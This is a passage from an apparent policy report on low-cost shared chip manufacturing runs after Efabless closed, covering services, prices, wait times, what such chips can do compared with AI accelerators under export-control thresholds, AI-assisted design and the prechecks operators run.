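Demand held up in the first months. ChipFoundry's second run closed on 10 November 2025, and Tiny Tapeout filled 98% of its chip on that run with 316 designs. In 2025 Tiny Tapeout sent 12 chips to three factories, run by SkyWater, IHP and GlobalFoundries. Its *2025 Year in Review* describes this as one chip a month. The figure overstates the recovery somewhat, because at least four of the 12 chips mainly carried designs that people had already submitted to an earlier run.

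The interruption also lasted longer for some customers than for others. European customers with digital designs could move to IHP within weeks. Tiny Tapeout's runs on SkyWater's process had been at most three months apart in 2024. Its last SkyWater submission through Efabless, TT09, was in November 2024, and its first through Cadence was in June 2025. Its next ordinary public run on that process closed in September, ten months after TT09.

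### Why replacements came so quickly

Because the kit was public, Cadence could offer SKY130 without asking designers to sign a confidentiality agreement for the kit, and people who had learned the process through Efabless could keep using it. Cadence (2025) quotes members of a student chip design course at the University of California, Berkeley, who switched to the Cadence shuttle after losing their earlier options. They had to adapt their work to standard cells that Cadence supplied, with help from its engineers, but two student chips went to manufacture. The OpenLane tools were also open source, so work on them could continue as LibreLane.

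An open kit and design tools are not enough to get a chip made. In the spring of 2025 anyone could still download SKY130 and finish a layout, but Tiny Tapeout had no SkyWater run to put it on. The replacement programmes also needed people who knew how to run a shuttle, a foundry willing to work with them, and customers or governments to pay. DiCorpo, Kassem and Ansell had years of experience with the earlier programmes. They might have started again even with a confidential kit, but each customer would have needed a new agreement with the foundry, and Tiny Tapeout could not have moved hundreds of strangers' designs to IHP in 16 days.

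Efabless's closure made it harder to control what people manufacture by supervising shuttle operators. Before March 2025, Efabless handled most small customers' designs for open processes, and its checks applied to nearly all of them. By the end of the year, a designer turned away by one operator could try several others, in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The number of factories did not grow in the same way. ChipFoundry and Cadence both send their designs to SkyWater, so switching between them would not help if SkyWater refused a design.

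## What can be ordered now, at what price and in what numbers?

In early December 2026, two operators are taking designs from anyone with a finished layout. Tiny Tapeout's current runs close on 7 December, and wafer.space is selling slots on its third run until 9 December. Tiny Tapeout stopped taking designs for ChipFoundry's latest SkyWater run on 30 November and plans its next run at IHP for March 2027.

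Other services accept only customers they have approved. Europractice and MOSIS 2.0, a relaunch of the American service from the 1980s, arrange runs at many foundries. The California-Pacific-Northwest AI Hardware Hub (NW-AI Hub), an American research network, runs a shuttle on TSMC's 28 nm process.

| Service | Process | Area per design | Price | Chips | Wait after deadline | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
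| Tiny Tapeout | 180 nm now; 130 nm on other runs | About 0.016 mm² per tile | About $300 with board | 1 | 6–12 months | Early-bird price for individuals only |
| wafer.space Run 3 | GlobalFoundries 180 nm | 4.9–20.14 mm² | $3,000–8,000 | 1,000 | Due April–June 2027 | No delivery to restricted countries |
| ChipFoundry | SkyWater 130 nm | About 10 mm² under Efabless | Unclear; about $10,000 under Efabless | Unclear; 100 under Efabless | 6–9 months | Run must be at least half full |
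| IHP open-source runs | IHP 130 nm | From 0.8 mm² | €1,000–2,800 per mm² | 20–40 | 6–8 months | Public design, signed agreement |
| Europractice | 7 nm to 350 nm | From 1 mm² on some runs | €10,609 for 1 mm² at TSMC 28 nm | 16–50 on many runs | Varies | Registration; often export forms and a confidentiality agreement |
| MOSIS 2.0 | Many, including GlobalFoundries' newer ones | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies | Researchers, start-ups and companies |
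| NW-AI Hub | TSMC 28 nm | About 1–16 mm² | Cost of the wafers | Whole wafers | About 4 months on an earlier 40 nm run | US organisations; chips stay in the US |

### One chip or a thousand

At Tiny Tapeout, the fee for a tile can be less than a third of the bill. For a run at IHP in September 2025, Tiny Tapeout charged €50 for a tile, €100 for a circuit board with the chip mounted on it and €25 for postage. Tiny Tapeout does not sell the chip without the board, so anyone who wants ten chips has to buy ten boards, and the early-bird price applies to only one of them. The service suits people who want to learn or to test an idea. By Tiny Tapeout's count, users submitted almost 1,900 designs to the nine ordinary runs that closed between January and November 2026.

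wafer.space sells a whole die, and always a thousand copies of it. wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing* gives 16 December 2026 as the deadline for finished layouts on Run 3 and expects to ship parts in the second quarter of 2027. The cheaper early-bird prices, which started at $2,000, ended on 30 September. The quarter-sized slot is new on this run.

| Slot | Die area | Area inside the standard pad ring | Standard price | Price per chip | Price per mm² of die |
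|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.14 mm² | 12.92 mm² | $8,000 | $8 | $0.40 |
| Half, wide | 9.95 mm² | 5.02 mm² | $5,000 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Half, tall | 9.92 mm² | 4.46 mm² | $5,000 | $5 | $0.50 |
| Quarter | 4.90 mm² | 1.73 mm² | $3,000 | $3 | $0.61 |

The pad ring, the border of electrical contacts around the circuit, takes up about a third of a full slot but almost two thirds of a quarter slot, so the quarter slot is worse value than its price suggests. Each square millimetre inside the ring costs $0.62 per chip in the full slot and $1.73 in the quarter slot. Customers can draw their own ring, or leave it out and use nearly the whole die. wafer.space will mount the chips on small circuit boards for another $1,500 per thousand, but only if they have the standard ring.

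Open and closed designs cost the same at wafer.space. Crowd Supply, an online shop for hardware projects, takes the orders and ships the chips worldwide, except to a list of restricted countries.

### How long delivery takes

Operators tend to deliver later than planned. In September 2025 Tiny Tapeout expected chips from its first ChipFoundry run in February 2026 and planned to ship boards around April. It now gives 7 May for the chips and 3 July for the boards. wafer.space's first run also came back about three months late. A similar delay to Run 3 would push delivery into the third quarter of 2027.

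The process also affects the wait. Tiny Tapeout expects to ship boards six months after the deadline for its current GlobalFoundries runs and seven months after its latest SkyWater deadline. Designs it sent to IHP in September 2026 should reach customers a year later. Four of its earlier runs through Efabless, closing between September 2023 and June 2024, took seven and a half to eight and a half months.

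### SkyWater's process after Efabless

ChipFoundry's current price is hard to establish. The company uses the same foundry as Efabless, which charged about $10,000 a slot, but its price may well be higher because it avoids starting a run it cannot pay for.

Cadence's service on the same process costs $10,000 for a design of up to 3.588 by 5.188 mm (18.6 mm²), according to SkyWater's *Lowering Barriers to Silicon*. The price includes 40 bare dies, or $250 a chip before packaging. The service's second run accepted designs until 16 January 2026, according to Design & Reuse.

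### IHP's move from loans to sales

IHP used to make open-source chips for free. It lists seven free runs between May 2024 and September 2025, with a total of 670 mm² available to designers. That area would have cost about €1.1 million at IHP's later open-source prices. A German public research project paid for the runs, and its money could fund only chips for non-commercial work such as teaching and research.

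This funding is also why IHP lends the chips from Tiny Tapeout's 2025 runs instead of selling them, for up to two years and only within the EU and Switzerland. Tiny Tapeout applied the same delivery limits to its second ordinary IHP run, which closed on 1 September 2025. It expected to ship the boards from that run in September 2026, so a two-year loan would end around September 2028.

The terms do not seem to apply to customers who buy their own area from IHP. The 2026 IHP prices published by Europractice cover customers outside the EU and include no loan condition. These prices are for education and publicly funded research, so a company planning a commercial product would have to ask for separate terms.

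The shipping rules for the designs that Tiny Tapeout sent to IHP in 2026 are less clear. In September 2025 the project was exploring looser rules for the following year, but whether IHP agreed to them is uncertain.

On a paid open-source run, a designer pays €1,500 per mm² for the ordinary 130 nm process if customers together order more than 100 mm², or €1,000 if they order more than 150 mm². The version with fast radio transistors costs €2,800 per mm². Participants must sign an agreement and publish their work. *Open-Silicon-MPW March 2026 Documentation* (Herman, 2026) told designers to put the layout in a public repository and assign it a licence. Customers can keep a design private on the same run for €3,600 per mm² at the standard rate.

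### Services for approved customers

Europractice gives access to much newer processes than any open kit. Its 2026 calendar includes two TSMC runs at 7 nm. It also sells small areas on some TSMC processes, where the standard price of the first square millimetre is €4,491 at 65 nm, €10,609 at 28 nm and €30,592 at 16 nm. Customers who qualify for a discount pay €8,509 at 28 nm. GlobalFoundries reserves its own small-area scheme for universities and research institutes.

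The same catalogue includes GlobalFoundries' open 180 nm process, at €913 per mm² with a minimum charge for 6 mm². A design as large as wafer.space's full slot would cost about €18,400 there, more than twice wafer.space's price. Ordering through the catalogue is also less simple than ordering online, because customers register well before the deadline and several of the foundries ask for export-control forms.

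Few of these runs let a customer order larger quantities. The foundry X-FAB, for instance, includes 50 dies in its price and sells up to 50 more at €25 each, if it has them.

The University of Southern California, which started MOSIS in 1981, relaunched it as MOSIS 2.0 in 2023 with backing from the US Department of Defense's Microelectronics Commons programme. James (2026), in *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*, reports that it now offers more than 35 shuttles and pairs each customer with an engineer. An agreement with GlobalFoundries, announced in July 2026, lets customers start on a shared run and later order their own mask set through the same service. They can use some of GlobalFoundries' more advanced processes, which have no open kits.

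The NW-AI Hub's TSMC shuttle has the tightest restrictions. The hub pays for the whole mask set, which costs more than $1.1 million, and participants pay for their wafers (Wong and Omid-Zohoor, 2026, *CXR Service Center & 28nm MPW Shuttle*). With 20 to 25 projects on the run, the mask subsidy is worth roughly $44,000 to $55,000 per project.

Only US organisations can take part in the NW-AI Hub's shuttle, and no wafer or chip may leave the country. Each participant must join the hub, sign a confidentiality agreement with the hub, the wafer broker and TSMC, and have a plan and money for adding something of its own on top of TSMC's circuits, such as a new type of memory or sensor. The hub began selecting projects in April, and its *Upcoming CXR MPW Shuttle* set 10 November 2026 as the target date for sending the designs to TSMC. A newcomer in December would have to wait for a later run.

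Participants get whole wafers. A mask can print an area of at most about 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, and a 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 60 complete exposures of that size. If each design appears once on the mask, one wafer yields about 60 copies of it.

### Cost per chip

The price per chip depends more on the number of copies than on the price per unit area. A full wafer.space slot costs $8,000 for 1,000 dies, or $8 each. IHP offered 20 samples at €1,500 per mm², according to Grabinski's August 2025 announcement. At that rate, a 20.14 mm² die costs about €30,000 for the 20 samples, or €1,500 per chip. Ignoring the exchange rate, the IHP order costs nearly four times as much in total but almost 190 times as much per chip, because it includes only a fiftieth as many chips.

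IHP's terms have since improved. Europractice's 2026 list includes 40 samples by default, which halves the price to about €755 a chip. If the run also attracts enough orders to bring the rate down to €1,000 per mm², a chip costs about €500.

IHP can be cheaper for small prototypes. At its higher rate, a 1 mm² circuit costs €1,500, well below the $3,000 for wafer.space's smallest slot. Someone who wants to measure a new amplifier in a laboratory has little use for wafer.space's 1,000 copies. But wafer.space offers far more to someone who wants to put a chip in a product or give one to everybody in a large organisation.

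### Ordering 100,000 chips

wafer.space can supply 1,000 copies cheaply because a wafer holds so many dies. GlobalFoundries makes them on wafers 200 mm across, as *wafer.space Delivers 1,000 Chips of Your Own Design* confirms. A common estimate for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die, and the second subtracts the dies lost at the curved edge. For d = 200 mm and A = 20.14 mm², the formula gives 1,560 − 99, or about 1,460. Saw lanes and manufacturing faults reduce this number somewhat.

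A thousand full-sized dies use about two thirds of a wafer's worth of silicon. On its first run, wafer.space sold whole uncut wafers as souvenirs for $2,000. If GlobalFoundries charges about that much for a wafer, the silicon in a full slot costs less than $1,400. The rest of the $8,000 slot price pays mainly for the customer's share of the masks, along with cutting, checking and the operator's costs.

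Slots are an expensive way to buy in bulk, because the customer pays a share of the mask cost with each slot. An order of 100,000 full-sized dies would need 100 slots, costing $800,000. Efabless's runs had 40 slots each, so if wafer.space's are similar, the order would fill two and a half runs.

A dedicated run, with masks for this design alone, would need about 69 wafers, which would cost $138,000 at $2,000 each. No good public figure exists for the price of a mask set on this process, but the $200,000 to $300,000 that Efabless paid for an entire SkyWater run is a reasonable substitute. The total would be $338,000 to $438,000, or about $3.40 to $4.40 a chip, roughly half the price of buying slots.

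The same assumptions give the volume at which a dedicated run becomes cheaper. If M is the price of the masks, W the price of a wafer, D the number of dies on it and p the price per die in a slot, the two options cost the same at

N = M / (p − W/D)

For full-sized dies, N is about 30,000 to 45,000 chips. For quarter-sized dies, which cost $3 each in a slot, N is 75,000 to 112,000. These figures are rough and exclude the extra engineering a company would want before paying for its own masks.

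No technical limit forces a buyer to go to the foundry at a particular volume. Before it closed, Efabless advertised shared masks for low and medium volumes (10,000 and 100,000 parts in its price table) and a dedicated mask set for a million or more. The GF180MCU PDK documentation refers customers to GlobalFoundries if they need larger designs or want to move towards production. For a full-sized chip, price becomes a reason to go to the foundry somewhere above 30,000 copies. Even then, a service such as MOSIS 2.0 can handle the order for some processes.

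Below that level, a customer can get a large number of chips without direct contact with the foundry. Ten full slots, for example, would provide 10,000 identical chips for $80,000. This matters for any rule that relies on foundries to know their customers, since GlobalFoundries would receive that order from wafer.space as part of a combined layout.

### Who owns the factories

Each of the cheap offers depends on one of three manufacturers. GlobalFoundries makes wafer.space's chips at its factory in Singapore, and IHP makes its own at its institute in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany. ChipFoundry and Cadence use SkyWater, which changed owners in 2026.

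IonQ completed its purchase of SkyWater on 31 July, about two months earlier than planned, according to Manufacturing Dive (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission had allowed the deal without conditions after its two leaders disagreed, Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry*. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wanted IonQ to guarantee fair access for rival quantum computing companies, several of which use SkyWater. Commissioner Mark Meador did not think the merger would reduce competition. They could not agree on an order, so Ferguson let the deal close.

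SkyWater now operates under its own name as a subsidiary of IonQ. Its chief executive, Thomas Sonderman, said in SkyWater's announcement that the company "remains fully committed" to all its foundry customers, but he made no specific promise about SKY130 or shared runs. The access terms that Ferguson proposed would have protected quantum companies rather than hobbyists and universities. IonQ could therefore decide that small shuttle orders are not worth the factory's time.

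So far there is little sign of that. Tiny Tapeout has sent designs to two ChipFoundry runs since the takeover and has scheduled three more SkyWater runs for 2027.

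## What can a chip from a shared run do, and who can design one?

wafer.space's first run had 40 slots, and wafer.space lists 29 public projects that went into them. They include a video games console on a chip, an eight-core chip that generates chess moves, a processor with 23 very small cores, and a replacement for the Z80, a popular 8-bit processor from the 1970s. One customer used a full slot for a die with a big wafer.space logo on it. The remaining projects are private, and the operator disguised their layouts in the map of the run that it published.

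### Example chips

| Chip | Function | Die area | Clock speed | Memory | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KianV | Processor that can run Linux | 20.1 mm² | Unclear; 30 MHz for an earlier version | 32 MiB on a separate chip | Made; Linux booted in simulation |
| FABulous FPGA | Chip that users can rewire | 20.1 mm² | Unclear | 3 KiB | Made and delivered |
| SlugTPU | AI accelerator | Unclear | Unclear | 2 KiB for data, 256 bytes for instructions | Dies due in late 2026 |

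KianV is a 32-bit processor that follows RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor understands. The version on wafer.space's first run has a memory management unit, which lets an operating system give each program its own protected memory. Ansell (2026) estimates in *Taping Out KianV* that it uses about 13 milliwatts. The designer had already run Linux on an FPGA version. A gate-by-gate simulation of the chip then took a month to reach the Linux login prompt. wafer.space was still shipping the chips when Ansell wrote in June, so the evidence that this version runs Linux came from simulation and FPGAs.

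A simpler KianV, without the memory management unit, runs a cut-down Linux. Several Tiny Tapeout runs have included it, and Ansell says tests of the finished chips confirmed that the core and its peripherals work. Tiny Tapeout's *KianV uLinux SoC* lists a 2024 version at 30 MHz, with a tested maximum of 34.5 MHz and 8 MiB of working memory. Both speeds are around a hundredth of a modern laptop's clock speed.

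The FABulous chip is itself an FPGA, so its owner decides what circuit to load after delivery, and the foundry cannot know what the chip will do. It contains 480 lookup tables, each of which stores an output for every combination of four inputs and can therefore act as any logic gate with up to four inputs. It also has six multipliers and six 512-byte memory blocks. The iCEBreaker, a popular hobby board, has 11 times as many lookup tables (5,280). mole99 announced in *wafer.space bare dies and CoB have arrived!* that the finished chips have arrived. The documentation for FABulous, the software that generated the layout, lists GlobalFoundries' open process among those on which its designs have worked.

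SlugTPU is an accelerator for neural networks whose numbers have been rounded to a few bits. According to wafer.space, it has an 8 by 8 grid of multipliers and a small pipeline that processes the results. It was on the second run, whose dies were due in the last quarter of 2026 (Ansell, *wafer.space GF180MCU Run 1*), so any testing on real silicon can only just have started.

The best public example of a wafer.space processor shown to work comes from Breaking Taps, who makes technical videos. *You Can Make A Microprocessor That's All Your Own* (List, 2026) describes the finished chip running simple programs, mounted on a circuit board and wired to a breadboard. The design is unusual because its programs consist of moves. For example, sending a number to the adder makes it add. The processor takes up a full slot and includes memory and peripherals.

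University groups have built more ambitious chips. In *Basilisk*, Gürkaynak and Benini describe ETH Zürich's 34 mm² chip of the same name as the first Linux-capable chip with an open-source route from hardware description to layout. The chip is about 70% larger than wafer.space's biggest slot.

### The distance from AI hardware

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results, using circuits called multiply-accumulate units. AI chips arrange these units in a grid called a systolic array, where each unit passes numbers to its neighbours, so the chip can use a number many times after fetching it once. SlugTPU's grid has 64 units. Google's AI chips use grids of up to 256 by 256, or 65,536 units, according to Tiny Tapeout's *int8 MAC*.

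US export controls compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is defined as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chipmakers do in their advertised speeds. Nvidia's widely used H200 AI chip performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives 15,832, which matches the TPP score in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. The highest of the main TPP thresholds is 4,800, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, which covers a 2025 correction to the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still used TPP in a January rule.

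SlugTPU's clock speed is unclear, but 50 MHz is a reasonable assumption. Tiny Tapeout lists that speed for a single 8-bit unit and for a 2 by 2 grid, described in *2x2 Systolic Array TPU*. With 64 units at 50 MHz, SlugTPU would perform 3.2 billion multiply-accumulates a second, or 0.0032 trillion. If it works with 8-bit numbers, then

TPP = 2 × 0.0032 × 8 ≈ 0.05

It would take about 94,000 SlugTPUs to reach 4,800, and about 309,000 to equal one H200.

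A designer who wanted only arithmetic could fill the whole die with multipliers. wafer.space's full slot has 12.92 mm² inside the standard pad ring, and two existing designs give an idea of how many would fit. The 8-bit unit at Tiny Tapeout takes up one tile, or about 0.016 mm². Julia Desmazes's 2 by 2 grid for IHP's process handles 16-bit numbers and includes circuits for finding faults. The project's code page, Essenceia's *Systolic Array with DFT v2*, gives its area as 126,685 square micrometres, or about 0.13 mm², and *2x2 Systolic array with DFT and bfloat16*, by Desmazes, gives its clock speed as 100 MHz.

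| Chip | Units | Clock speed | TPP | Chips needed to reach 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlugTPU (assumed 8-bit) | 64 | 50 MHz (assumed) | 0.05 | 94,000 |
| Full slot of 8-bit units | 807 | 50 MHz | 0.65 | 7,400 |
| Full slot of 16-bit units | 408 | 100 MHz | 1.3 | 3,700 |

These estimates for a filled die are generous because they leave no room for memory or control circuits, and the 16-bit design is for a denser process than wafer.space's. Even so, they come to only 0.03 to 0.06 TPP per square millimetre. The US rules also set thresholds for performance density, a similar ratio, and the highest is 5.92.

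Four to eight full slots at $8,000 each would provide enough dies for a combined TPP of 4,800. But TPP is a score for one chip, and thousands of weak chips are much less useful than one strong chip with the same total, mainly because of memory.

KianV exchanges data with its external memory 16 bits, or two bytes, at a time. At 50 MHz that is at most 100 megabytes a second. The H200's memory supplies 4.8 terabytes a second, 48,000 times as much. If each 8-bit multiplication needs a new number from memory, 100 megabytes a second can supply only two of the 807 multipliers on a filled die, leaving the other 805 idle.

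A systolic array reduces memory reads by reusing each number many times. Reuse helps less when a language model generates an answer for a single user, because the chip has to read nearly all the model's stored numbers, called weights, for each new word or part of a word. Reading a billion one-byte weights once would take ten seconds over the KianV connection and about a fifth of a millisecond on the H200.

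The designer can't easily widen the connection. The memory already uses 39 of KianV's 54 signals, and a full slot's standard ring has 56 signal contacts. If all 56 carried data at 50 MHz, the total would be 350 megabytes a second. A machine built from thousands of these chips would have to pass intermediate results through the same contacts.

Slow connections limit even tiny accelerators. Tiny Tapeout's *FP4 Sparse Mini-TPU* describes a chip that does all its arithmetic on one unit, because more units would barely make it faster. Loading the numbers for one small matrix multiplication takes at least 3,456 clock cycles, or about a third of a millisecond at 10 MHz, and the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

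Power is harder to compare because the figures are for different kinds of chips. Google's TPU v4, made on a 7 nm process, performs 275 trillion operations a second and typically uses about 200 watts, according to *A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support* (Jouppi and Swing, 2023). That is about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If KianV uses 13 milliwatts at 30 MHz, it uses about 430 picojoules per clock tick, or about 600 times as much, and it usually needs several ticks per instruction.

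A grid of multipliers would be more energy-efficient than KianV, since a processor spends much of its energy fetching and decoding instructions. But the energy to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage. Circuits on GlobalFoundries' open process run at 3.3 or 5 volts, and AI chips at around 0.8, so the voltage alone raises the energy at least 17-fold. At 17 times the energy, matching one TPU v4 would take about 3.4 kilowatts, and the larger transistors would probably make the real figure considerably higher.

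Nobody could build a useful substitute for a modern AI chip this way, because the processes are old and the connections are few. Sharing a wafer does not cause these limits, since Europractice's approved customers can share a run at 7 nm, the same generation as the TPU v4.

### Jobs that need little logic

Many chips do work that is slow by electronic standards. A typical motor controller switches the current on and off about 20,000 times a second. A chip running at 50 MHz has 2,500 clock ticks in each on-off cycle, plenty of time to read a sensor and adjust the speed. Tiny Tapeout's sixth run, in 2024, included a fan controller, several stepper-motor drivers and a general controller for motors and actuators.

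The same is true of some radio equipment. Tiny Tapeout's *TTSKY25b heads to ChipFoundry with 316 designs* (2025) mentions a transmitter for WSPR, a system that amateur radio operators use to test how far a weak signal travels. One short message takes nearly two minutes to send. IHP's process can support faster radio circuits.

Sensors often need good analogue circuits but very little digital logic. A group led by Mehdi Saligane, now at Brown University, used open-source tools and GlobalFoundries' kit to design a chip that reads flexible graphene sensors, including one that detects a bending finger. Ansell (2025), in *Building Real Sensors with GF180MCU*, reports that the group published its results in an IEEE magazine, including measurements from real silicon, making the chip one of the better-documented on the process.

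A chip from a shared run can also hold encryption circuits. Tiny Tapeout's 2024 run included several parts of ciphers, and a chip called Cloneless1 took a full slot at wafer.space. Cloneless1 encrypts data with a secret that depends on tiny manufacturing differences between dies, so someone who copied the layout would not get the secret. Ansell's *wafer.space GF180MCU Run 2* shows a finished die that its designer, Thorben Moos, mounted in a ceramic package, but the chip's security needs separate tests.

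Some machine learning is possible if the task is narrow enough. µTheia, a design on wafer.space's second run, sorts patterns of movement into categories. Its input comes from a camera that outputs only the pixels that have changed, so it has far less data to process than it would with full video.

Hidden functions can be small too. Two projects on Tiny Tapeout's 2024 run had "Hardware Trojan" in their titles, a term for a circuit with a concealed and usually harmful function. One was a 4-bit adder and subtractor, among the simplest useful circuits. The designers labelled these openly, but customers write their own titles and could leave such a label out.

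An old process is therefore good enough for a chip that runs a pump, opens a lock, reads a sensor or signs a message. Manufacturers still use processes of this age for such chips.

### People who design these chips

Beginners can now submit a design within days. In October 2026, 90 people attended a three-day event at Riga Technical University in Latvia. Tiny Tapeout's *Chipathon 2026 at Riga Technical University* reports 75 tapeouts, which are submitted designs rather than finished chips. The following month, Tiny Tapeout taught 29 people at Supercon, a hardware conference in Pasadena, California. In Singapore, ArtScience Museum is holding public workshops where visitors spend an afternoon designing a chip on a laptop. The museum has its own shared run, with designs due on 7 December, according to Open Silicon SG's *Anyone should be able to make a chip*.

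In Tiny Tapeout's standard workshop, participants draw a single transistor and simulate a logic gate, then generate a layout file and submit it. They don't have to install the back-end tools or know the design rules, because the service runs the software for them. More than 30 of the projects on the 2024 run, with titles such as *Dice*, *Some_LEDs* and *First TT Project*, came from Wokwi, a website where people can connect logic gates on screen.

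Attendance figures are therefore a better measure of how easy it is to submit something than of how many people can design a useful chip. A beginner's circuit may have a few dozen gates, whereas a processor like KianV needs tens of thousands or more. Ambitious hobbyists and students design circuits between these extremes, such as the *8-Bit CPU In a Week* and the *14 Hour Simple Computer* in the 2024 run.

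Analogue design usually takes more training, because the designer has to size and draw individual transistors. Even so, a Japanese community called ISHI-KAI put 14 novices' circuits, including amplifiers and analogue-to-digital converters, on wafer.space's first run. For testing, the group added contacts that fine needles can touch and arranged to borrow equipment from professors and companies.

Designing a full-sized digital chip alone is a serious project, but several people have done it. List describes getting a design ready for wafer.space as a level or two harder than passing a circuit board manufacturer's checks. Most of these designers built on existing work. KianV, for example, uses wafer.space's free project template, which supplies a pad ring and settings for LibreLane. Anyone can now also study or reuse the 29 public designs from the first run.

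So far, students and enthusiasts have designed most of the AI accelerators made on shared runs. Six students at the University of Washington designed two versions of a multiplier grid, with the units connected differently in each, and compared their power use, speed and area. Their poster, *Systolic Array Matrix Multiplication Accelerator (SAMMA) ASIC Tape-out and Comparison* (Borus, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), lists TSMC and Apple as sponsors. The students used industry-standard design software, which a hobbyist would struggle to afford. A small grid of multipliers is simple to describe in Verilog, but a competitive product needs much more, including fast memory, advanced packaging and software.

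### When the first chips don't work

The first batch of a new chip, called first silicon, often has faults. The best-known case in open-source design is Google's first free run, which included Sylvain Munaut's PyFive test chips. Because of a problem in the design tools, people expected that the chips wouldn't work at all, but Munaut's *Bringing chips back from the dead* shows that some parts could be made to work.

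People usually describe the fault on that run as a timing error. A value has to reach a flip-flop before the clock ticks and stay there briefly afterwards. The user can often get a chip working by slowing the clock if a value arrives too late, but this doesn't help if the next value arrives too early and overwrites the current one, because both flip-flops involved respond to the same tick. Timing analysis should catch both errors before manufacture, but only if the tools and their models of the process are right, and in 2020 the tools and models were both new.

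A fault in a shared block affects everyone who uses it, which is a good reason to use a slot for test circuits. Edwards, the former Efabless executive, put two chips on wafer.space's first run to try out new memory blocks, contacts and standard cells. One chip connects memories of 256, 512 and 1,024 bytes directly to its pins so that he can test each separately. Other customers on the run measured leakage current and tested fuses that store settings permanently.

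Designers know about some faults before the chip is made. One design in the 2024 Tiny Tapeout run, a decoder for an old display, has a title that begins with "\*NOT WORKING\*". The designer presumably noticed the fault too late to fix it, and the layout went to the foundry with the others.

The tools and kits have improved since 2020. Tiny Tapeout's first design through wafer.space displayed a screensaver on a monitor, and several of the processors described above run programs. But public results probably make success look more common than it is, since people are more likely to film a chip that works than one that doesn't. After a failure, the designer has to find the fault, pay for another slot and wait another six months or more. Someone who needs a dependable chip should budget for at least two runs.

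### Designs written by AI

*Chip-Chat*, a 2023 paper by Blocklove, Garg, Karri and Pearce, describes how an engineer designed an 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The model wrote all the Verilog, and the team sent the design to a SkyWater shuttle. The engineer still had to plan the work, run the tests and tell the model what had gone wrong.

Others soon did the same. Tiny Tapeout's sixth run included a small neural network described in its title as designed by ChatGPT, and the project shipped boards from that run in December 2024. AI-written circuits have therefore existed in silicon for at least two years, though not every design on a delivered board necessarily works.

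Newer systems require less expertise. Krupp, Venn and Wehn (2026) added a chat assistant to Tiny Tapeout's browser tools to help users with the hardware description and layout. In a 90-minute session, 18 high-school students with no experience of chip design used it to produce eight designs that draw pictures on a screen, all ready for manufacture on a 130 nm process. The designs were small, and the result is for finished layouts, not tested chips.

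Verkor, an American start-up, went much further in 2026 with an agent, an AI system that carries out a long task by itself. Its paper *Design Conductor* reports that the agent turned a short written specification into a complete RISC-V processor layout in about half a day. Timing software predicts that the processor would run at about 1.5 GHz, some 50 times faster than the 2024 KianV. But the agent used ASAP7, the academic 7 nm kit that no factory can make chips with, and most of the speed advantage comes from that hypothetical process.

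These results show that AI can do much of the work between an idea and a layout file. It can't shorten the months a chip spends at the foundry, and a model can get a specification wrong and then write tests that repeat the mistake, which an experienced designer is more likely to notice. For small controllers and similar circuits, though, many people no longer need training to produce a layout that a shuttle operator would accept.

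## What do shuttle operators check before a design is made?

A shuttle operator puts layouts from unrelated customers on the same masks, so it has to make sure that the foundry can print each one and that no design will spoil the others. An automated set of tests called the precheck does most of this checking. Operators also check their customers to some extent. They collect names and payments, and some ask what a chip is for or have customers make promises in a contract. A few publish every design they accept, so outsiders can look for problems.

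### The precheck step by step

The most detailed public list of tests comes with ChipFoundry's *cf-precheck*, a free program for designs on SkyWater's process. Several of its 16 tests repeat the sign-off checks that designers run themselves. The table groups the tests by purpose and adds two checks from other kits.

| Check | What the software looks for | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| File format | The right name for the top-level block; no illegal names, broken paths or cells with no area | The operator, which has to merge the files |
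| Design rules | Shapes that the foundry can print, with corners on its drawing grid | The foundry and other customers |
| Density | A suitable amount of metal in every part of a layer | The foundry and other customers |
| Boundary | No changes outside the customer's own area | The operator and other customers |
| Layout versus schematic | Wiring that matches the customer's netlist | The customer |
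| Antenna (other kits) | Long wires that could damage transistors during manufacture | The customer |
| Pads and seal ring (other kits) | Contacts of the right size, and an unbroken border around the die | The packaging firm and the customer |

A badly drawn shape can harm neighbouring dies because a thin sliver of the light-sensitive film may peel off and land on them. Density matters because the foundry polishes each layer before adding the next, and areas with different amounts of metal wear down at different rates.

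For the boundary check, the program overlays the customer's layout on a clean copy of the operator's frame and flags any difference outside the permitted area. A troubleshooting guide for an older version, on the code-hosting site FOSS EDA Tools, explains how to locate each stray shape.

ChipFoundry's list has no antenna check, although LibreLane runs one while it builds the layout. The rule files for GlobalFoundries' open process, also on FOSS EDA Tools, include antenna, density and connectivity checks, but users have to turn each one on. IHP's *Physical & Design Verification* describes a minimal precheck covering density, pad dimensions, the seal ring and forbidden layers.

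None of these tests depends on what the circuit is for. The layout-versus-schematic check comes closest, but it compares the layout with a netlist from the same customer. If a law required the chip to include a proof checker and the customer left it out of both files, the files would still match and the design would pass.

An operator could use the boundary check to enforce a mandated feature by putting the feature in its harness, where software could automatically confirm that the customer had not altered it. The customer's circuit might still ignore the feature, and the method would not work at wafer.space, where customers can use nearly the whole die.

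Efabless's precheck used to cover more than the layout. A log from August 2023 in UNIC-CASS's *4.6 Running precheck and getting the design ready for tapeout* lists 14 tests. The first looked for an approved open-source licence, and another covered documentation. At one stage the software also searched project files for the words "blacklist", "whitelist" and "slave". ChipFoundry's current list has no licence or documentation test, so its precheck now covers only the technical design.

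### Compulsory checks

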